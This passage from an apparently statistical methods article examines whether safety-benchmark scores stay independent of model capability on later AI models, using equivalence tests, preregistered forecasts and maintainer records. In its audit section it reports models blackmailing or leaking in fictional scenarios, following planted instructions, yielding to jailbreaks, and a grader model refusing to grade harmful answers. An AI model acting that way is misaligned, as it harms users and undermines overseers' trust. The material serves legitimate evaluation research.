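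The record therefore needs a written failure condition. Under a minimum-effect test, the reverse of an equivalence test, the prediction fails if the 90% interval lies entirely above 0.4 or entirely below −0.4. If the interval crosses either limit, the result is undecided. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* also recommends careful wording for a pass. A pass means the maker has rejected correlations beyond ±0.4, with a known error rate, but has not shown that the correlation is zero.

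### An invented example

In this invented example, a benchmark's maker writes 900 items, filters them on 23 models and keeps 100. The maker leaves another 12 models from the same period out of the filtering. The maker registers the prediction with a margin of 0.4, and 18 months later 60 models from 25 developers qualify. They count as about 50 independent models under a formula in the registered plan. The benchmark therefore passes if the observed correlation is within 0.18 of zero and fails if it is beyond 0.58 in either direction.

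| Observed correlation | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | −0.16 to 0.31 | Pass |
| 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.50 | Undecided |
| 0.65 | 0.49 to 0.77 | Fail |

The middle result is significantly different from zero, even at the 95% level, but the true correlation could be well inside the margin or somewhat outside it. With several hundred models, a correlation of 0.15 would also be significantly different from zero, yet it would pass.

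Undecided results will be common. If the filtering left a true correlation of 0.49, as in the earlier example with 23 models, this test would pass the benchmark less than 1% of the time, fail it about 19% of the time, and be undecided about 80% of the time. The maker should therefore also write down what happens after an undecided result. The most sensible rule is that the claim of flatness lapses until a larger cohort supports it. Otherwise, a maker could keep running small tests and never have to withdraw the claim.

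### Reading a failure

If the result is 0.65, the maker should first check the correlation on the 12 held-back models. They come from the same period as the construction roster, so changes in how developers train models cannot explain a difference between the two groups. If the correlation was 0.03 on the roster but is already about 0.6 on the held-back models, selection error is the likely cause. If it is near zero on both and jumps only among later models, the models have probably changed, or developers have trained on the published items.

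The 800 discarded items help distinguish these explanations, provided the maker has kept them private and also runs them on the later models. The figures below are idealised average correlations between single items and capability, and the last two rows assume no selection error.

| Explanation | Kept items: roster, held back, later | Discarded items: roster, held back, later |
|---|---|---|
| Selection error | 0.00, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.42, 0.42 |
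| Changed models | 0.00, 0.00, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.67 |
| Training on published items | 0.00, 0.00, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 |

If selection error is the cause, the kept and discarded items move towards each other, because chance had exaggerated the difference between them. The kept items move much further, since the filter picked them for extreme results. Both sets should rise if the models have changed in a way that affects the whole subject, but only the kept items should rise if the more capable models have learned the published items. An average of 0.22 per item is compatible with a total of 0.65, because adding up many items magnifies the trend.

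The comparison between kept and discarded items is fairly robust to unusual models, because the same models answer both sets. The comparison between groups of models is weaker. With 12 held-back models, the correlation in that group would have to be below about 0.06 to differ clearly from 0.65 at the 95% level. A benchmark maker can strengthen this second comparison by holding back more models or by also repeatedly splitting the full set of models at random.

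Discarded items are also an imperfect control, because the filter removed them for being different. A better control is a random share of the kept items that the maker never publishes. These passed the same filter, so if later models do better on the public items than on the private ones, publication is the most likely reason. However, a developer who reads the benchmark and writes similar training questions could raise scores on both sets, which would look like a general change in the models.

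Even if the evidence points to changed models, the cause may still be capability, because safety scores that were unrelated to capability in the construction roster can start to rise or fall with it among stronger models. The maker can check this by comparing later models within the roster's capability range with those above it. A trend only in the stronger group suggests that the relation changes at higher capability, while a trend in both groups suggests that developers now train models differently. With 60 models, both groups will be small, so the comparison can suggest a prediction for the next cohort but is unlikely to settle the cause.

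## How earlier dated predictions fared when new models arrived

A few researchers have fixed a relation between benchmarks and then tested it on later models. Others have imitated this by sorting existing models by release date. Their work concerns capability, so it provides little evidence about whether safety scores stay flat. It does show that the procedure can be done, and that later models are often harder to predict than held-out models from the same period.

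### Forecasts published in May 2024

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to predict how strong models would do on difficult tasks without training any models themselves. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. Three principal components captured about 97% of the variance in these scores. For each difficult task, they fitted an S-shaped curve that turns a model's three component scores $s_1,s_2,s_3$ into a predicted accuracy $Y$:

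$$\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y}=\beta_1 s_1+\beta_2 s_2+\beta_3 s_3+\alpha .$$

They began with existing models, fitting the curves on 47 weaker ones and comparing the forecasts with the results of 30 stronger ones. The weaker models had taken no more training compute than Llama 2 7B. On four of the tasks, models seem to improve suddenly: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The curves predicted the stronger models' accuracy well, and much better than curves based on training compute.

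However, Ruan and colleagues already had the stronger models' results when they made some of their choices. They used three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. Both choices are reasonable, but a test on models that didn't exist when the choices were made is more convincing.

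In May 2024 they published the fitted formulas in an appendix and promised to report on new models four months later. Anyone with a model's benchmark scores could apply the formulas by hand. The one for GSM8K when the model answers without writing out its reasoning ("naive prompting") has the form

$$\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y}=\sum_{k=1}^{7}w_k x_k-5.97 ,$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_7$ are the model's scores, between 0 and 1, on the other seven benchmarks. HumanEval has the largest weight (1.92) and MMLU the next largest (1.53), while TruthfulQA hardly counts (0.16). The seven weights add up to 7.01.

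For Llama 2 70B, one of the 30 stronger models, this gives 17%. The matching formula for answers with written-out reasoning gives 60%.

By 1 September 2024, Ruan and colleagues had collected 20 new base models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The forecasts for the four sudden-improvement tasks held, even for Llama 3.1 405B. Those for GSM8K with written-out reasoning were also reasonable. Ruan and colleagues called the forecast for naive prompting "a bit off", though it followed the general trend and did better than a forecast from training compute. The naive-prompting formula would forecast only 74% even for a model with perfect scores on all seven inputs, a weakness that anyone could have spotted in May.

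Two of the published formulas predict scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, which test models as agents, but Ruan and colleagues report no results for new models on either. Their September update also shows good forecasts for GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, but these don't count as preregistered because the curves were newly fitted with new compute limits. The researchers also didn't say in advance how large an error would count as a failure.

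Still, a benchmark maker whose claim covers models in general could test it fairly soon, since 20 new models arrived in about four months, although 20 models from eight families provide less information than 20 independent ones. Collecting 20 frontier models would take longer, roughly ten months at the rate Amin's full panel grew from January 2025 to March 2026.

The same data also show how the reversal on TruthfulQA, one of the eight inputs, could have made a frozen relation fail on later models. Scores fell from 42.9% for the smallest model to 35.4% for the largest in the 2022 OPT family, but rose from 38.3% to 59.6% in the 2024 Qwen1.5 family. A forecast fitted to OPT would have had the wrong sign for Qwen1.5.

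### A regression frozen in March 2026

Amin fitted a straight line between two capability benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The data were the 34 frontier models released up to March 2026, and the correlation was 0.72. The line was

$$\text{GPQA}=0.513\times\text{SWE-bench}+46.4 .$$

Amin then compared the line with five models released in April. All five fell within the 95% prediction interval, with GPQA scores ranging from 0.3 points below the line to 2.9 points above it.

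This was an easy test to pass, because the prediction interval extends 16.2 points either side of the line. For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench, the interval runs from 71% to 104%, so no GPQA score could have fallen above it. The April models were also similar to the strongest March ones. The 17 March models that scored above 74% on SWE-bench averaged 87.2% on GPQA. Predicting that average for every new model, whatever its SWE-bench score, would have missed by at most 7.0 points and by 3.0 on average. The line missed by 2.0 on average, but with only five models, that difference is weak evidence that the line predicts better.

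There are other reasons for caution. GLM-5.1, one of the five, has the same two scores as its predecessor, GLM-5, which was in the March data. Most of the scores were reported by the models' own developers. Amin's statement is also the only evidence that the line was fixed before the April releases, because the paper appeared after them.

The paper also makes seven predictions about later releases, with deadlines and written conditions for success and failure. One, similar in form to a flatness claim, is that the correlation between SWE-bench and GPQA will exceed 0.5 on any panel of more than 30 frontier models by May 2027. The prediction fails if the correlation is below 0.3, and values in between are inconclusive.

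Another prediction shows that a single new model can break a pattern among the top models. Amin predicts that SWE-bench will stop separating the best models by December 2026, with the top five scoring within 2 points of one another. In the March data they already did. But Claude Opus 4.7, one of the April models, scored 87.6% and widened the gap between first and fifth place to 7.0 points, more than the 5 points that would count as failure. Other models may have narrowed the gap since.

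### Splitting existing models by date

A researcher who doesn't want to wait for new models can choose a past date, fit a relation on the models that existed then, and test it on models released later. The later results are already available, so this isn't preregistration, but it allows a direct comparison with random hold-outs.

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, did this for methods that pick a few benchmarks and use a new model's scores on them to predict its scores on the rest. The measure of success was $R^2$, the share of variance that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every model the old models' average. As a control, Smola divided the same models at random into groups of the same sizes. These are some of the results for the method the paper recommends, with five benchmarks selected:

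| Data | Old models | New models | $R^2$ on new models | $R^2$ on random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 30 | 61 | 0.718 | 0.694 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2, split at January 2025 | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.698 |
| MTEB (text-embedding models) | 263 | 57 | 0.734 | 0.784 |
| Epoch AI's data, split at January 2025 | 119 | 158 | 0.635 | 0.409 |

This $R^2$ is higher when a forecast correctly predicts that new models are better across the board. That can make new models look easier to predict than random ones, as they do in three of the four rows. If every new model scored 20 points above the old average, a forecast of "20 points higher" for all of them would earn a high $R^2$ without telling any two of them apart.

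To remove this credit, Smola measured the errors against the new models' own average. On HELM Lite, the $R^2$ for new models then fell to 0.371, compared with about 0.68 for random splits. Every other selection method lost a similar amount, so the drop came from the new models rather than the choice of benchmarks. On Epoch AI's data, the $R^2$ measured this way was −0.963, and no method scored above zero. A negative score means that the forecasts were less accurate than giving every new model the new models' average.

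This adjustment matters for flatness because a capability correlation within a later cohort also compares new models only with one another. A wrong prediction about which new models will be safer is still wrong even if the new models are generally safer or more capable.

This evidence is limited, however, because each row uses a single split by date and the adjusted figures have no confidence intervals. The new MTEB models also had fewer published scores than the models in the control, which may explain part of their deficit. On the Open LLM Leaderboard there was no loss before the adjustment, probably because many submitted models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. Whether a model is new may matter less than whether it differs from the models already tested. The HELM Lite results also suggest this. When Smola held out one model family at a time, the average $R^2$ was 0.382, compared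 with 0.719 for random hold-outs.

### Predicting a new model from a few of its scores

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiles 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. More than three-quarters of the possible model-benchmark pairs have no score. The paper's method, BenchPress, fills in the missing scores by assuming that an overall level and two other numbers for each model and each benchmark determine most of the scores.

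The test of BenchPress on new releases covered 27 models from the period between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 published scores. This period was chosen before any prediction errors were examined. For each model, BenchPress was fitted only on models released earlier, given one, five or ten of the new model's scores, and used to predict the others. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

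Part of this fall is automatic, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. For a model with 31 scores, the average number in the paper's table, revealing ten sets about a third of the errors to zero. If the errors on the hidden scores followed a bell curve and did not shrink, the median error would still fall from 9.20 to about 7.5 with five known scores and 4.7 with ten. The real medians are well below these figures, so the extra scores also improved the predictions of the hidden ones.

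The date restriction was also incomplete because it applied only to the data used for each fit. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had picked BenchPress from many candidate methods by testing them on the whole table, including the 27 target models. Imitating a prediction made in the past requires both choosing and fitting the method on the older models alone.

Another of their experiments measured how quickly old data become less useful for prediction. They divided the 84 models into thirds by release date and predicted scores for the newest third from three known scores per model. Predictions fitted on the middle third were more accurate than those fitted on the oldest third ($p=0.002$). Relations between benchmarks therefore seem to go out of date gradually, which is a reason to retest a flatness claim with each new cohort.

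### Stronger models are harder to predict than random ones

Later models tend to be more capable, which can make their benchmark scores harder to predict. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of estimating a model's full benchmark score from a small subset of items, using 19 benchmarks. When the new models were similar to those used for fitting, the simple method of drawing items at random and fitting a regression to predict the rest worked very well. When the new models were stronger, accuracy dropped markedly, and few methods beat the plain average of a random sample of items. A method that Zhang and colleagues designed did beat it consistently, but only modestly. They conclude that such prediction fails "just when it is most needed", when researchers are evaluating new models of unknown ability.

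*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found much the same. It ranked models by their true scores, fitted each method on the bottom 50% or 70%, and tested it on the top 30%. In the harder setting, averaging a random sample of items beat every method fitted on the weaker models except one, which used the same statistical idea as Zhang and colleagues' method. That one was clearly worse than the others when the test models resembled the fitted ones. A benchmark maker who compared methods only on randomly held-out models would therefore have rejected the one that works best on stronger models.

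These failures seem to conflict with the success of Ruan and colleagues, whose curves also ran from weaker models to stronger ones. Those curves probably held because they connect total scores, which average over many items and rise fairly smoothly with ability. Methods that pick items depend on new models finding the same items hard as old models did, a pattern that changes sooner. Filtering a safety benchmark for flatness also picks items by how existing models answered them, so the failures are probably the better guide to how it will fare. Checking flatness on a random quarter of the existing models is therefore an easier test than the claim about future models requires.

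### Why a strong relation needs fewer models than a flat one

Amin's five April models are too few to tell us much about the size of errors, but they are enough to show that the two benchmarks are still related. The correlation between their SWE-bench and GPQA scores is 0.94. Fisher's transformation, which is rough for so few models, gives a 95% interval from about 0.31 to nearly 1, so a correlation of zero is unlikely. Five models could not have shown that the benchmarks were unrelated, because even a correlation of exactly zero would have given an interval from −0.88 to 0.88.

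The number of models needed depends on the distance between the true correlation and the nearest value that the test has to rule out. On Fisher's scale, a correlation of 0.72 lies 0.91 from zero. A correlation of zero lies only 0.42 from a margin of 0.4. Since the number of models grows with the inverse square of this distance, the flat claim needs several times as many:

| Claim about the later cohort | True correlation | Independent models for an 80% chance of confirming it |
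|---|---|---|
| The correlation is not zero | 0.9 | 7 |
| The correlation is not zero | 0.72 | 13 |
| The correlation is within 0.4 of zero | 0 | 51 |
| The correlation is within 0.1 of 0.72 | 0.72 | 205 |
| The correlation is within 0.1 of zero | 0 | 854 |

The comparison between 13 and 51 models is a little unfair, because "not zero" is a much vaguer claim than "close to zero". But even when both correlations are estimated to the same precision, as in the last two rows, the one near zero needs about four times as many models, because estimates vary more from sample to sample when the true correlation is weak.

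Measurement error also pulls correlations towards zero, which makes a strong relation harder to confirm but can make a safety benchmark that tracks capability look independent of it. Ruan and colleagues' forecasts held on new models, which was also evidence that the scores were good enough to reveal a relation. A flat result doesn't provide that evidence. The maker of a safety benchmark can get it separately by registering a second prediction for the same cohort, for example that two capability benchmarks with a strong correlation on the construction roster will still have one. If that correlation has vanished too, the later models may be too alike, or the scores too noisy, for the flat result to be good evidence of independence.

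## A 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks extended to newer models

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit that Youting Wang and four colleagues released in July 2026, is the closest published test of whether a safety-capability relation holds on newer models. Wang's team mainly asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent can use one safety score in place of another. They also measured how safety scores relate to general ability, then added newer models and rechecked two of those relations.

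### The models and the tests

The original panel had up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, made by nine developers. OpenAI made six of them, and Anthropic, Google and Cohere made one each. Not every model completed every test, and most of the tests were never run on the new models.

| Test | What the model has to do | Original models | New models |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Recognise unsafe actions in 571 records of agents at work | 21 | 5 |
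| InjecAgent | Ignore instructions planted in its data (300 cases) | 22 | 0 |
| AgentHarm | Not carry out 44 harmful multi-step tasks | 19 | 0 |
| AgentDojo | Ignore planted instructions while doing office tasks (100 cases) | 5 | 0 |
| Blackmail and leaking | Avoid both in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios | 21 | 19 |
| Jailbreaks | Refuse 50 forbidden requests, each under three jailbreak templates | 22 | 20 |
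| τ²-bench | Complete 40 ordinary retail tasks | 20 | 0 |

The first four are the benchmarks under audit, and the other three are outside measures for comparison. The capability score averages a model's standardised results on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Wang and colleagues ran both tests themselves instead of using developers' published figures. The score covers exam-style knowledge and reasoning, so it may miss skills that agents need, such as planning and using tools. DeepSeek-R1 has no capability score because its GPQA runs were unstable, which leaves 21 original models.

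Among these, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success on τ²-bench, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. The τ²-bench correlation is a useful check on the near-zero jailbreak result, because it shows that the capability score was good enough to reveal a relation where one existed. The negative correlation means that more capable models tended to blackmail or leak more, with large exceptions. For example, Mistral Large did so in 85% of decisions, but o3-mini, a much stronger model on GPQA, did so in 1%.

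AgentHarm safety scores also appear almost unrelated to capability. Across 18 models with published scores, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and developer-reported GPQA scores is about 0.12. It rises to about 0.29 without Llama 3.1 8B, which has the highest safety score (0.89) but the second-lowest GPQA score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so, as with the phone-use agents, some of the apparent independence may come from a weak model's inability to do harm.

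### More models from the same period

Two early results changed a great deal as the original panel grew. One was the correlation, mentioned earlier, between R-Judge specificity (the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless) and AgentHarm safety. It went from −0.64 at seven models, which had suggested a trade-off, to +0.02 at 18. The later figure is also uncertain, because leaving out one developer at a time moves it between −0.22 and +0.39.

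The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20. Fisher's formula gives an interval of 0.43 to 0.97 for the nine-model figure, which excludes 0.16, but the formula assumes a random sample and the first nine models were not one. The MMLU scores may also have come from different sources in the two calculations, since Wang and colleagues replaced developers' figures with their own at some point.

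Here a larger panel made a benchmark look flatter. But the added models were from the same period, so these two cases are evidence about small samples, not about what happens when models improve.

A flat result on one safety benchmark can't be carried over to another that ranks models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. W is 1 when all the rankings match and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings.

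Agreement below chance is odd, but two features of the data may explain it. Ten of the 11 models with complete results tied at zero successful attacks on InjecAgent, so that test could barely rank them. On AgentDojo, every attack supposedly succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although none succeeded against them on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues regard the AgentDojo result as genuine because it was consistent across office settings. Accidentally reversed scoring would produce equally consistent results, so someone should rule it out before relying on the comparison.

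### Adding newer models

Wang and colleagues expanded the panel in two stages between 7 and 12 July 2026, according to their records. The first stage began as a check on a different result, a capability-adjusted correlation of +0.41 between R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail and leaks across 18 models. They tried eight more models and set a stopping threshold of 0.30. The correlation across all 25 eligible models was +0.23, so they stopped running R-Judge.

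They had also noticed that the tendency of more capable models to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks was weakening. On 9 July they wrote a second plan, with 17 more candidate models and a new prediction about that relation. Of the 25 candidates in the two stages, five dropped out of both safety tests for technical reasons, such as too few usable answers on the capability tests. A sixth, MiniMax-M3, stayed only in the jailbreak test because too many of its answers in the blackmail and leaking scenarios were cut off.

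| Models | Number | Correlation of capability with avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| Added in the first stage | 6 | +0.54 |
| Added in the second stage | 13 | +0.01 |
| All new models | 19 | +0.07 |
| Old and new together | 40 | −0.16 |

The original figure is −0.45 here instead of −0.44 because the capability scale in this table covers old and new models together.

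The row for all new models is the closest to a test of prospective flatness. Its 95% interval, by Fisher's formula, is about −0.40 to +0.51. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.4 would be inconclusive, because the 90% interval reaches +0.45. The data also don't establish that the relation changed. Comparing the 21 old models with the 19 new ones, treating all as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.11. Wang and colleagues compared the original panel with the pooled one, allowing for the overlap, and estimated a change of +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78.

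A different mix of developers doesn't seem to explain the shift. In sets of 21 models drawn from the pool with the original panel's mix, the median correlation was −0.17. Measurement error can also make the correlation look weaker. Models' results on the blackmail and leaking scenarios agreed only moderately, which gives the combined score an estimated reliability of 0.70. A true correlation of −0.50 would therefore appear as about −0.42.

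The correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability rose from +0.08 across the 21 original models to +0.34 across all 41, with an interval from +0.03 to +0.60. The interval for the change runs from −0.14 to +0.69, so this rise may be chance too. The original figure was not good evidence of a near-zero correlation, since its 90% interval ran from about −0.30 to +0.44. With a margin of 0.4, the benchmark would have been classed as undecided both before and after the expansion.

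Wang and colleagues do not report a separate jailbreak correlation for the 20 new models. A prospective test needs that number, since pooling old and new models can create a trend that doesn't exist within either group.

At least one of the "newer" models may not be newer than the original panel. The researchers chose the candidates from a list rather than by a cut-off date, and the first stage appears to include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, within the original panel's period. They also didn't rerun τ²-bench, so there is no result like the +0.60 to show that the capability score still predicts anything for the new models.

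### The written prediction

The plan of 9 July predicted that the pooled correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks would lie between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The prediction would fail if the correlation was −0.35 or lower with a p-value below 0.05.

The estimate of −0.16 fell within the range, and the failure condition was not met. But the interval, from −0.54 to +0.22, includes −0.44, so one of the two predictions was wrong, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

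The failure condition was also very hard to meet, because they already had results for 27 of the 40 models when they wrote the plan. If groups of models have similar averages and spreads, their pooled correlation is roughly the average of the separate correlations, weighted by group size. This approximation gives −0.15 here, close to the actual −0.16. By the same arithmetic, the last 13 models would have needed a correlation of about −0.60 to bring the pooled figure down to −0.35. If those 13 had matched the original −0.45 exactly, the pooled figure would have been about −0.30, and the prediction would have missed its range without failing, even though the old relation had persisted unchanged.

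The two halves of the prediction could also conflict. With 40 models, Fisher's formula gives an interval that excludes −0.44 only if the estimate is above about −0.15, so an estimate near the bottom of the predicted range would satisfy the first half but fail the second. Excluding −0.44 also would not have shown that the relation had changed, because the original estimate was itself uncertain, with an interval from −0.85 to +0.09.

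Wang and colleagues don't call any of this preregistered, because it has no independent timestamp and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. The run dates in their data files are fixed values that don't record when the data arrived. The pooled panel also contains the models whose results prompted the prediction, so they treat the pooled result as a check on how much the correlation depends on the choice of models, not as independent confirmation. A prediction about only the last 13 models would have avoided that problem, but 13 models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The correlation among them is +0.01, with an interval from about −0.55 to +0.56.

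Nobody had filtered the items in these tests for flatness, so the movements in the correlations don't measure the selection error of a filtered benchmark. A milder kind of selection may have contributed to them, because researchers tend to follow up correlations that stand out, and those are likely to shrink in new data. The same changes in the models would affect a filtered benchmark, and any trend its filter had hidden by chance would also return.

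### Different trends within developers

Six developers had at least four models in the expanded panel, enough to calculate a correlation within each.

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
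| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

If these patterns are real, an overall correlation near zero can be an average of developers' opposite trends, and it depends on how many models each developer contributes. A later cohort with many OpenAI and Anthropic models could show safety rising with capability, while one with many Google and Mistral models could show it falling, even if no developer had changed its methods. One developer's trend can also differ between safety tests. Qwen's more capable models resisted jailbreaks better but blackmailed and leaked more.

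However, the individual correlations are weak evidence. With only four models, a rank correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, occurs by chance three times in four. None of the twelve correlations is significant at the 5% level, including Mistral's −1.00.

Models of similar capability can differ widely in safety. Among three models with capability scores of about 0.8, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Developers' choices may explain much of this difference, but the capability score may also leave out some ability that matters in these scenarios.

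### Studies that come close to a preregistered test

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a preregistered test of whether a safety benchmark filtered for flatness stays flat on later models, though several studies contain parts of such a test.

Desai and colleagues compared older and newer models without making a prediction beforehand. They split their 53 models at October 2024 and repeated nine analyses on each half, and eight of the nine results held in both. In one of those eight, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark, by 0.04 among the older models and 0.06 among the newer ones. This difference could stay stable even if correlations changed sign, because it is based on averages of their absolute values. For example, a correlation could move from −0.3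 to +0.3 without affecting it.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) states the expectation that capability and resistance to attacks may vary differently across models, and says that a consistently strong positive correlation between them would count as evidence against this. It sets no numerical threshold for that correlation and presents its ten-model audit as an illustration, not a test.

*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark of clinical omission, reports an equivalence test on a correlation with the intensity of models' safety training, not with capability. Across five models, the correlation was 0.10, with a 90% interval from −0.79 to +0.85. The test could not establish equivalence within the margin of 0.3, and no result from five models could have done so.

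Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often particular models would misbehave. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they forecast rates in 20 categories and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across this and two earlier releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But in a preregistered comparison for GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, so forecasts can correlate strongly with actual rates and still predict changes poorly.

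*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) lists 11 forecasts about models due between May and October 2026. One is that Claude Opus 4.8 will score between 9 and 10 on a safety measure, and any lower score counts as a miss. The forecasts have clear failure conditions but, like the July plans, were not registered with an outside party.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) properly tested the rule for choosing later models, though on a different subject. It addresses the risk that researchers who use language models in their studies will pick whichever model or settings give the result they want. The protocol, registered with an outside service on 25 March 2026, required testing mid-tier conversational models that four named companies released after that date, with written exclusions. Six models qualified.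 Only the first, Grok 4.20, counted as the confirmatory test, and the other five were used to check whether the result lasted.

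## How maintainers can publish flatness measurements over time

Passing on one later cohort doesn't show that a benchmark will stay independent of capability on the models released after it. To keep claiming that it does, the maintainer (whoever looks after the benchmark once it is public, often its maker) has to repeat the measurement on each new cohort and publish every result. A maintainer can do this simply with a flatness record, a dated and versioned document with one entry for each cohort.

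### What an entry contains

The entry below continues the earlier example of a 100-item benchmark tested on 60 later models. Everything in it is invented.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version 1.0, 100 items, frozen 15 January 2027 |
| Scorer | Open-weight judge model, prompt version 1.0; agreed with human graders on 94% of 300 answers |
| Capability score | Linked scale with parameters saved on 15 January 2027 |
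| Original prediction | Correlation between −0.4 and 0.4, registered 1 February 2027 |
| Cohort | 60 models from 25 developers, first released 1 March 2027 to 31 August 2028; counts as 50 independent models; list attached |
| Correlation | 0.08 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.31) |
| Slope | 0.6 points of safety per standard deviation of capability (90% interval −1.3 to 2.6) |
| Results by developer | Average correlation 0.15 within the six developers with four or more models; range −0.6 to 0.8 |
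| Floor and ceiling | No models within two points of the minimum, 7 of 60 within two points of the maximum |
| Exclusions | 3 of 63 eligible models: two interface failures, one with too many unreadable answers |
| Item-level responses | Public for 80 items, available to auditors for 20 private ones |
| Result | Pass; the claim expires on 30 June 2030 unless renewed |

The capability field needs to include the index version because indexes change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which documents one of the best-known indexes, lists nine versions between January and November 2026. None of the ten tests in the January index remained in it unchanged by November.

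The model list needs more than names. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the access date, the interface, the inference settings and, for open-weight models, a checksum of the weights.

The exclusions field should cover answers that the scorer failed to grade, because these failures may not be random. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, tried several language models as graders on five safety benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8% of the HarmBench answers from DBRX, one of the least safe models, while GPT-4o graded all of them. Claude often refused to grade harmful answers, so it left the most ungraded for weaker models that had produced more of them. Dropping the ungraded answers would make those models look safer than they are and lower the capability correlation.

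### Adding a cohort

The maintainer scores each new cohort separately, then updates a cumulative average on Fisher's scale. Suppose three more cohorts follow the one above, each again equivalent to 50 independent models, and the correlation rises slowly. These figures are also invented, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Cohort | This cohort | Latest two cohorts | All cohorts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
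| 1 | 0.08 (−0.16 to 0.31) | – | 0.08 (−0.16 to 0.31) |
| 2 | 0.15 (−0.09 to 0.37) | 0.12 (−0.05 to 0.28) | 0.12 (−0.05 to 0.28) |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.04 to 0.48) | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.37) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.30) |
| 4 | 0.38 (0.16 to 0.56) | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.47) | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.33) |

With a margin of 0.4, the cumulative average passes every time, even though the newest cohort has a correlation of 0.38. The average covers models released over six years, so it is a poor basis for claims about current ones.

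Testing only the newest cohort is too strict. A benchmark with a true correlation of zero would not pass about one time in five, and over four cohorts would have a 61% chance of losing its claim at least once. Averaging the latest two cohorts seems a reasonable compromise. Such a benchmark would then pass about 99% of the time, though in the example the claim lapses at the fourth cohort instead of the third.

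A fitted trend across the four cohorts would be weak evidence of a real increase. The rise from 0.08 to 0.38 looks steady, but its two-sided p-value is about 0.10.

The maintainer should write down the consequences of each result before the second cohort arrives. One possible set of rules is:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The latest two cohorts pass | The claim stands until the next due date |
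| They are undecided | The claim lapses, and measurement continues |
| Their 90% interval lies entirely beyond the margin | The maintainer withdraws the claim for this version |
| One cohort's correlation differs significantly from zero | The record carries a warning, whether or not the claim stands |
| More than a third of models score near the maximum | The cohort is void, and the maintainer prepares a new version |
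| Items or scoring rules change | A new version starts with no prospective evidence |

### Correcting for repeated checks

The warning rule is the most prone to false alarms. If the true correlation is zero and each check has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false warning in four independent cohorts is $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%. After ten cohorts it is 40%. The withdrawal rule produces very few false alarms, because a truly flat benchmark would almost never produce an interval entirely beyond 0.4.

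The same arithmetic favours the maintainer when the benchmark isn't flat. If the true correlation is exactly 0.4, each cohort has up to a 5% chance of passing, so four cohorts give up to a 19% chance of at least one pass. An old pass therefore shouldn't be enough to support a current claim of flatness.

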